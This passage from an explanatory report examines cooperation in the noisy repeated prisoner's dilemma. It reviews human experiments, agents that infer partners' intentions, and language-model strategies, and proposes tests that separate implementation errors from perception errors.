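| Cooperation in the last four matches | No errors | Errors, intention hidden | Errors, intention shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit 1.5 times the cost | 49% | 32% | 60% |
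| Benefit 4 times the cost | 78% | 59% | 75% |

Showing participants their partners' intended moves brought cooperation back to roughly the level without errors. When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, participants responded to the intended move 82% of the time. According to the strategy estimates, 77% of participants in the low-benefit game and 69% in the high-benefit game ignored outcomes.

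The rest used outcomes in different ways. When the benefit was low, about 15% followed a rule that counted a partner's accidental defection as a defection and gave no credit for accidental cooperation. When the benefit was high, about 19% retaliated only if the partner had intended to defect and actually did. Rand and colleagues suggest that someone who dislikes earning less than their partner might punish even an accident if there is little cooperation to lose. They could not test this against the alternative explanation that an accident makes people fear the partner will now defect on purpose.

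Participants also needed less memory when they could see intentions. Among those using cooperative strategies in the high-benefit game, 81% looked back no further than the previous round, compared with 43% when intentions were hidden. Participants who couldn't see intentions probably looked further back to work out whether a partner's defections were deliberate.

Showing intentions also changed which strategy had the highest expected score. In the low-benefit game with hidden intentions, always defecting scored highest, at 3.7. With intentions shown, always defecting scored 4.1, while tit-for-tat based on the partner's intentions scored 5.5.

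One weakness is that Rand and colleagues took the hidden-intention results, and the high-benefit results without errors, from earlier sessions that paired participants differently. They cite an analysis of other experiments in which the pairing method made no difference to cooperation. Another limit is that the computer reported intentions truthfully. Ana would have less reason to believe Ben's own claim that he forgot the last posting day, because he could say the same after a deliberate defection.

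The experiment also doesn't establish whether people accept punishment for their own slips. When intentions were hidden, participants had all the information contrite tit-for-tat (CTFT) needs, but none of the 17 strategies in the final estimate was contrite.

### Generous partners

Van Lange and colleagues provide some evidence on that question. Their participants could give a partner up to ten coins per round, each worth twice as much to the partner as to the giver. The partner was a program that began by giving six coins and then followed either tit-for-tat or tit-for-tat plus one. According to Rand and colleagues, participants were told they were playing with real people. In the conditions with errors, the computer removed two coins from the intended gift in 8 of the 53 rounds.

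Participants knew that the computer would change some decisions. According to the instructions, it would notify the giver of each change but not the recipient. Van Lange and colleagues describe this as a mixture of failed implementation and misperception. In this report's terms, it is an implementation error with the intention hidden, because the coins really were missing and both sides knew how many had arrived.

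| Average number of coins participants intended to give | Tit-for-tat partner | Tit-for-tat plus one partner |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 7.63 | 6.77 |
| Errors in both players' gifts | 5.15 | 6.81 |
| Errors in the participant's gifts only | 5.47 | 6.57 |
| Errors in the partner's gifts only | 4.60 | 6.30 |

Errors sharply reduced giving to the tit-for-tat partner but had no significant effect on giving to the generous partner. Participants also rated the tit-for-tat partner as less kind and more selfish when there were errors. Without errors, participants gave slightly less to the generous partner than to the tit-for-tat partner, but the difference was not significant.

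The third row is the most relevant to contrition. Errors affected only the participant's gifts, the computer reported each failure, and the partner matched what it had received. A contrite participant would have accepted the smaller gift in return and kept giving as before. Yet participants with a tit-for-tat partner intended to give about two coins fewer than they did without errors. Many people apparently don't follow CTFT even when they know the fault is theirs. However, the incentives were weak, since the coins earned only supposed raffle tickets for a book voucher.

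### An experiment that separates the two errors

None of these experiments creates both kinds of error in the same game. Comparing them with one another would not fill the gap, because they also differ in payoffs, match length and error rate. A direct test needs the same game in every treatment and the following differences when Ben intends to cooperate:

| Treatment | Ben's actual move | What Ben sees | What Ana sees |
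|---|---|---|---|
| No error | C | His own C | C |
| Known failure | D | His own D | D |
| Known failure, intention shown | D | His own D | D, and that he intended C |
| Unnoticed failure | D | His own C | D |
| Private misreading | C | His own C | D |
| Shared misreading | C | His own C, and that Ana saw D | D |

In a known failure, unlike a private misreading, Ben knows about the defection and Ana does not receive the benefit. An unnoticed failure separates these two effects because it differs from a known failure only in what Ben knows, and from a private misreading only in whether Ana receives the benefit. If cooperation is lower after unnoticed failures than after known ones, the cause is the loss of a shared history.

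Comparing private with shared misreadings tests the value of a common record. The third treatment repeats the test of visible intentions. Testing correlated errors would require further treatments. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) study signals whose correlation depends on both players' moves, but they do so under public monitoring.

The software must withhold each round's payoffs until the match ends, because players could otherwise use them to detect the errors. The instructions should also describe every error in the same style. In a follow-up by Rand and colleagues, 96 people rated how intentional a bad outcome was after a cooperative choice. They rated it less intentional when the instructions said that the computer might change a choice (2.27 on a seven-point scale) than when the instructions described the choice as a lottery with the same odds (3.33).

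Overall cooperation rates are a poor way to compare the treatments. If players intend to cooperate 90% of the time and the computer reverses 10% of their moves, they actually cooperate in only 82% of rounds, even if nobody retaliates. The experimenter should therefore record intended moves, actual moves and what each player saw, and track what happens after each error.

Suppose the error occurs in round 1, after steady cooperation, and Ana defects in round 2. The next moves distinguish several rules:

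| Rule | Ben in round 3, after a known failure | Ben in round 3, after a private misreading | Ana in round 4, after a private misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | D | D | D |
| GTFT, g = 1/3 | C with probability 1/3 | C with probability 1/3 | C with probability 1/3 if Ben defected |
| CTFT | C | D | D |
| Don't Look Back in Anger | C | D | C |
| Pavlov | C | D | C |

The most useful measurement is how often Ben cooperates in round 3. If he does so more often after a known failure than after an unnoticed one, he is accepting punishment for a mistake he knows he made. The last two rules predict the same moves in this table, but they differ in round 2 after a known failure, when a Pavlov player defects and a player using Don't Look Back in Anger cooperates.

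The moves alone do not show why Ben retaliated. After some rounds, the software could ask both players what each of them did and what they think the other believes happened, and pay a small bonus for correct answers. After a private misreading, Ben should report that both cooperated, while Ana should report that he defected. The questions might make players suspect an error, so a second group should play without the questions.

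Such an experiment needs many matches. If matches average 20 rounds and 5% of moves go wrong, a fully cooperative pair will make about two errors per match, and Ana will not retaliate after all of them. Each treatment needs about 42 independent cases to distinguish a 60% chance that Ben cooperates in round 3 from a 30% chance, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Cases from the same pair are not independent, so the experimenter should recruit enough pairs for each case to come from a different one.

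## Building an artificial agent that must interpret noisy observations

An artificial agent in the middle of a game has only its own signals, whereas an experimenter can look up which moves went wrong. Before responding to a bad signal, the agent can estimate how likely it is that its partner defected deliberately, defected by mistake, or cooperated and was misread. Tit-for-tat (TFT) makes no such estimate and responds to every signal as if it were accurate. Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) forgives a fixed share of bad signals, regardless of the partner's earlier moves.

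### How likely is a real defection?

Suppose a program makes Ana's decisions. It estimates that Ben cooperates 95% of the time, and it misreads 5% of his moves in either direction. In 400 rounds, Ben cooperates 380 times, and the program mistakes 19 of these for defections. He defects 20 times, and the program correctly identifies 19 of them. It therefore records 38 defections, of which 19 are real, so each has a 50% chance of being real.

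If p is the chance that Ben cooperates and ε is the misreading rate, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an observed defection was real:

(1 − p)(1 − ε) / [(1 − p)(1 − ε) + pε]

The answer depends heavily on p, the program's estimate before it sees the signal (its prior).

| Chance that Ben cooperates | Observed defection is real, 5% misreading | Observed defection is real, 20% misreading |
|---|---|---|
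| 50% | 95% | 80% |
| 80% | 83% | 50% |
| 90% | 68% | 31% |
| 95% | 50% | 17% |
| 99% | 16% | 4% |

A misreading is the more likely explanation whenever p is above 1 − ε. Mahadew and Shock (2026) derive the same boundary for implementation errors in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*. In their case, the agent knows which move the partner made but has to infer whether the partner intended it.

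The prior also has to fit the situation. If Ben plays TFT and Ana has just defected, he will probably defect too, so a signal that he defected is almost certainly correct. An agent therefore needs a separate prior for each situation it can be in.

Such estimates take a long time to learn. If Ben always cooperates, the program will see defections in 5% of rounds. If he cooperates 95% of the time, it will see them in 9.5%. Over the 20 rounds the friends can expect to play, the difference is about one apparent defection. The program would need more than 200 rounds to tell the two cases apart reliably, so in a short relationship the starting estimate matters more than the evidence.

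Finding out whether Ben has stopped cooperating altogether is much easier. Suppose the program assigns a 5% probability to this and assumes that he otherwise always cooperates. One bad signal raises the probability to 50%. A second bad signal raises it to 95%, while a good one returns it to 5%. If Ben has stopped, Ana loses 1 by waiting a month. If he hasn't, and he plays TFT, retaliating at once would start an alternation in which the pair loses 2 every round.

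### What the partner saw

Even if Ana correctly infers Ben's move, she does not know how he read hers. If Ben plays TFT and misreads 5% of her moves, he cooperates 95% of the time as long as she cooperates, as in the example above. When she sees a defection, either she has just misread him or he misread her the month before, and the two are equally likely. In the first case Ben thinks they are both cooperating, while in the second he thinks that Ana defected and that he has retaliated.

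Ana can infer what Ben saw only from his next move, which she may also misread. To track what he saw, her program must estimate his record of the game as well as his moves. Ben's program may be doing the same for Ana, so each program would have to estimate the other's estimate.

Ana can often choose the right move without knowing which player misread the other. Against a partner who uses TFT or contrite tit-for-tat (CTFT), cooperating after a doubtful signal restores mutual cooperation in either case. But if she always does this, Ben can defect deliberately and she will treat it as an error. Her program therefore needs to detect when apparent errors become too frequent.

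### The Derived Belief Strategy

*Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes such a program, built for a 2005 tournament. The program, Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), models its partner with four rules, one for each combination of moves in the last round. It starts by assuming that the partner plays TFT, revises the rules as it observes more of the partner's moves, and searches ahead for the moves that would earn it the most against this model.

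When a partner has responded to the same situation in the same way several times in a row, DBS treats that response as a fixed rule. Au and Nau's example uses a threshold of three. In other situations, DBS estimates a probability, giving each round three quarters of the weight of the round after it.

If the partner then breaks a fixed rule, DBS keeps the rule and counts violations. A move that fits the rule resets the count to zero. If the count exceeds a threshold, which was four in the best version, DBS treats the partner's behaviour as changed and starts learning it again. The threshold has to be fairly high because several errors can occur in a row. When 10% of a player's moves go wrong, the chance of at least two errors in a row over 200 rounds is 84%, and of at least three in a row, 16%.

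Suppose Ana uses DBS, Ben uses TFT, and they have been cooperating for some time. If Ben defects by mistake, Ana still expects him to copy her, so she keeps cooperating and he cooperates in the next round. If Ana defects by mistake without noticing, Ben retaliates once. His defection looks unprovoked to her, but she tolerates it and cooperation resumes. The same tolerance would also work if either player misread a move, since Ana responds to a single surprise the same way whatever its cause.

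The tournament had 165 entries, which played games of 200 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0). Each move had a 10% chance of changing into its opposite. The best version of DBS came third with an average of 408.0 points per game. The two programs ahead of it, with 433.8 and 414.1, each had 19 accomplices that gave up their own points to raise the leader's score. Those two teams averaged 379.9 and 351.7 across all their programs.

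The table compares the best version of DBS with TFT and Tit for Two Tats (TF2T). The percentages cover games against entries outside such teams, and the scores cover all games.

| | TFT | TF2T | DBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 33% | 55% | 54% |
| Only the opponent defected | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Only the program itself defected | 20% | 11% | 13% |
| Both defected | 27% | 14% | 19% |
| Average score per game | 388.2 | 388.4 | 408.0 |
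| Rank | 33 | 30 | 3 |

DBS reached mutual cooperation about as often as TF2T, but opponents exploited it less. However, its advantage over TFT was only about 0.1 points a round, and some of its success came from facing opponents with simple, predictable rules. Au and Nau point out that a "hypocrite" could exploit DBS by playing TFT but occasionally defecting on purpose, because DBS cannot distinguish those defections from noise.

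According to Au and Nau, the tournament included mis-implementations but no misperceptions. They considered contrition of little use there because no program knew whether noise had changed its own move. Since these implementation errors went unnoticed, they left the players with different histories, as misperceptions do. The result is therefore more relevant to perception errors than the term "mis-implementation" suggests.

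Au, Kraus and Nau later turned noise detection into a wrapper for any existing strategy. They tested it in noisy versions of two other repeated games, Chicken and Battle of the Sexes.

### Inferring what a partner values

DBS predicts a partner's moves but does not model the reasons for them. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent that infers its partner's preferences. Its utility is its own payoff plus B times its partner's payoff, where B is the probability it assigns to the partner having the same preferences as itself.

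With the parcel payoffs, cooperating is worth 3B − 1 to a Reciprocator, so it cooperates if B is above one third. B starts at 50%. In the simplest version, the remaining probability is split equally between a selfish type, which cares only about its own payoff, and an altruistic type, which values both players' payoffs equally. After each move, the agent updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule, allowing for the known chance that the partner made that move by mistake.

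An original calculation with a 5% error rate shows that the agent's forgiveness depends on when a defection occurs. If Ben defects in the first round, Ana's belief that he is a Reciprocator falls from 50% to 9%, and she stops cooperating. If he cooperates once and then defects, her belief returns to 50%, and she continues to cooperate. After ten cooperative moves and one defection, her belief is 67%. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues likewise report that the agent forgives early errors less readily than later ones. GTFT would forgive at the same rate in all three cases.

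To interpret Ben's defection, Ana also has to consider what he believes about her, since a Reciprocator defects against a partner it considers selfish. Tracking beliefs about beliefs about beliefs soon becomes unmanageable. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by assuming that players who observe an interaction all see the same thing and know that they do. The model then needs only one set of beliefs for both players, based on what both have seen. This works for implementation errors, but after a misreading the assumption is false and neither player knows it.

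The simulations let successful types spread through a population. In one set, the payoffs and available actions changed between interactions. When pairs had nine interactions each, Reciprocators outcompeted selfish players as long as the rate of action errors was below 30%. Another set used the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, with constant defectors, unconditional cooperators, TFT, GTFT, Pavlov, an extortion strategy and Forgiver, which defects only once after being exploited. Cooperation among these strategies broke down when more than 10% of moves went wrong, but adding Reciprocators let it survive at two to three times that rate.

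The comparison puts GTFT at an unnecessary disadvantage. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set its forgiveness rate g at 0.66, the best value for b = 3 and c = 1 when there are no errors. With those payoffs, once more than about 1% of moves go wrong, this rate exceeds the deterrence limit even in an endless relationship, so partners gain by defecting. A less generous version might have done better. But the Reciprocator also outcompeted every deterministic rule based on the last round, so its success doesn't depend only on a badly tuned GTFT.

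All of these repeated games had only action errors, so both players saw the actual move. Perception errors appear only in simulations in which players never meet the same partner twice and judge one another by watching. When everyone could watch every interaction, cooperation survived action errors in more than 20% of moves, but selfish players took over once the perception error rate reached 7.5%. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explain that perception errors give players different evidence, while each player assumes the others saw the same evidence.

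### Learning agents that infer intentions

Mahadew and Shock compared two kinds of agent that learn during the game how their partner behaves. One assumes that its partner intended every move it observes. The other knows the true error rate and treats each move as noisy evidence of the partner's hidden intention. Both use active inference, a method that chooses actions partly for their expected payoff and partly for the information they will provide.

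In Mahadew and Shock's article, noise reverses the moves themselves and both players see the result, so these are implementation errors, even though the article calls the moves "observations". The table shows how often two agents of the same kind both cooperated in trial runs of 1,000 rounds, with the settings Mahadew and Shock chose for their main experiment.

| Share of moves reversed | Agents that infer intentions | Agents that take moves at face value |
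|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 92% |
| 5% | 82% | 64% |
| 10% | 74% | 57% |
| 15% | 37% | 46% |
| 20% | 13% | 33% |

In the main experiment, with 5,000 rounds and 30 repetitions, the agents that infer intentions both cooperated in 80% of rounds at an error rate of 5%, 60% at 10%, and 25% at 15%. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because even if both players always intended to cooperate, both moves would succeed in only 90%, 81% and 72% of rounds.

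Inference therefore helped when errors were rare and hurt when they were common. At an error rate of 15%, the agents were still good at telling accidents from hostility, but each had become less confident that its partner would go on cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation. Each agent's estimate of that chance was 95.4% at an error rate of 5%, 90.7% at 10% and 76.1% at 15%. The first two estimates are just above the boundary of 1 − ε, and the third is well below its boundary of 85%. Once one agent retaliated, the other correctly recognised the retaliation as intentional and retaliated too, which lowered both estimates further. There was no sudden collapse against TFT, whose rule never changes.

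How often the agents updated their model of the partner made an even larger difference. At an error rate of 5%, agents that infer intentions both cooperated in 82% of rounds when they updated the model every 50 rounds, and in 16% when they updated it every 5. DBS also updates slowly, waiting for several violations before it revises its model of the partner.

The comparison between the two kinds of agent is not quite fair, because only one of them knew the error rate. Mahadew and Shock acknowledge this but argue that an agent with no concept of intention could not have used the information. They also mention that an agent that takes moves at face value but starts with an allowance for noise recovers much of the advantage.

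### Language models

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked the language models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompts described the game and asked for an aggressive, a cooperative or a neutral strategy. GPT-4o then turned each strategy into a program, and the programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs. In the noisy matches, each move had a 10% chance of changing into its opposite, so the errors were implementation errors here too.

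Some prompts described the game directly. Others presented it as a story, such as a negotiation over trade, and then asked the model to turn its plan into a strategy for the game. The table gives the average payoff per round when cooperative strategies from the same model and prompt played each other.

| | No errors | 10% of moves reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct prompt | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o, story prompt | 2.82 | 2.74 |
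| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct prompt | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, story prompt | 2.64 | 2.51 |

With 10% of moves reversed, two players who always intend to cooperate would average 2.89 points per round, and two TFT players would average 2.25. Claude's strategies from the direct prompt did worse than TFT, although they had cooperated almost perfectly when there were no errors. This is possibly because they often compared their own total score with the opponent's. A single accidental defection creates a five-point gap, which such a strategy may treat as exploitation.

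For both models, the story prompt gave the lower payoff when there were no errors but the higher payoff when there were. A developer who tested the prompts only without errors would have chosen the one that does worse in a noisy setting.

Other experiments let language models choose each move themselves, usually without adding errors. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played ten-round games in which both players saw the full history of moves and payoffs, so the design ruled out perception errors.

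Models can behave erratically even without added noise. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares each model's moves with the most similar standard rule. The moves departed from that rule in about 7% of rounds for Grok 4.20 and Qwen3 235B, 11% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 21% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. The paper treats these departures as equivalent to implementation errors, but some may be deliberate, since a model could be following a sensible rule that isn't one of the standard ones. Either way, a partner who expects a standard rule will see unexplained defections.

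*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) comes somewhat closer to private monitoring. In part of its theory, moves are public but each agent sees only its own payoffs, which vary randomly. The agents may therefore disagree about what a round was worth, but not about who defected.

None of these experiments with language models or learning agents changes only what a player sees, and a search found no published experiments that do. Claims that an artificial agent can cooperate "under noise" are therefore based on experiments with implementation errors, which are easier to repair than perception errors.

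### A test with three conditions

A developer can fill this gap with a small test. The agent plays a fixed partner program in three conditions with the same error rate, say 5% of each player's moves. CTFT is a good choice of partner because it never forgives at random and depends on its record of who is in the wrong. When an error affects a cooperative move by the partner, the conditions differ as follows:

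| Condition | Actual move | Partner's record | Agent's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped action | D | D | D |
| Flipped observation | C | C | D |
| Shared log | C | D | D |

Errors in the agent's own moves work the same way with the roles reversed. In the third condition, both players see the same log of all moves. The partner acts on the log even when it is wrong, as Ben does with the courier's page. The first and third conditions differ in whether the benefit of cooperation is lost, and the second and third differ in whether both players have the same record.

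Developers who use reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error, may know these monitoring arrangements by other names. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), perfect monitoring corresponds to full observability of the players' actions, public monitoring to a shared noisy observation, and private monitoring to a separate noisy observation for each agent. The first of the three conditions needs full observability, the second needs a separate noisy observation for each agent, and the third needs a shared noisy observation.

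Before testing an agent, the developer should check the software by running pairs of known strategies. Over long matches with errors in both directions, the actual cooperation rates should be close to the values below. The first two columns of figures are the long-run rates given earlier for implementation and perception errors, and the third is another original calculation.

| Both players use | Flipped actions | Flipped observations | Shared log |
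|---|---|---|---|
| CTFT | 90.9% | 50% | 95.5% |
| GTFT, g = 1/3 | 87.5% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Pavlov | 86.5% | 86.5% | 90.5% |
| TFT | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Contrite tit-for-tat (CTFT) shows most clearly why the test also needs a shared log. It fails when observations are flipped, but it does best of all when both players see the same log, even with just as many mistakes in it.

The agent should receive the same instructions in every condition, except for the description of who sees what. It should know the error rate either in all conditions or in none. As in the experiment with people, the software has to withhold payoffs until the end of the match. The software should also choose in advance which moves the errors will affect and use the same list for all three conditions.

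For language models, the wording and layout of the history must also stay the same. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tests whether the framing of the game, the format of the model's persona and the form of its memory change its behaviour, with 30 runs per condition. A few matches with the error rate set to zero would show how often the model departs from its usual rule on its own. If it does so in 20% of rounds, the effect of a 5% error rate will be hard to see.

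An agent that always cooperates would do well in all three conditions, since a CTFT partner would intend to cooperate with it about 95% of the time. The developer should therefore repeat the test with a partner that always defects. A good agent soon stops cooperating with that partner, except for occasional attempts to restart cooperation.

An agent's moves do not show whether it understands the situation, so the developer can also ask it two questions after it sees a defection by a partner that has been cooperating. The first is how likely it is that the partner really defected. The answer is 100% with flipped actions, although about half of those defections will be accidents, and about 50% with flipped observations or a shared log. The second is whether the partner's record also shows a defection. It certainly does with flipped actions or a shared log, but the chance is only about 50% with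 flipped observations. An agent that answers only the first question well may refuse to act on a log entry it thinks is false, and so start a conflict that the log would have prevented.

Finally, the agent should play against a copy of itself. Mahadew and Shock found that cooperation collapsed when two intention-inferring agents played each other, but not when one played TFT, so testing only against fixed partners would have missed the collapse.
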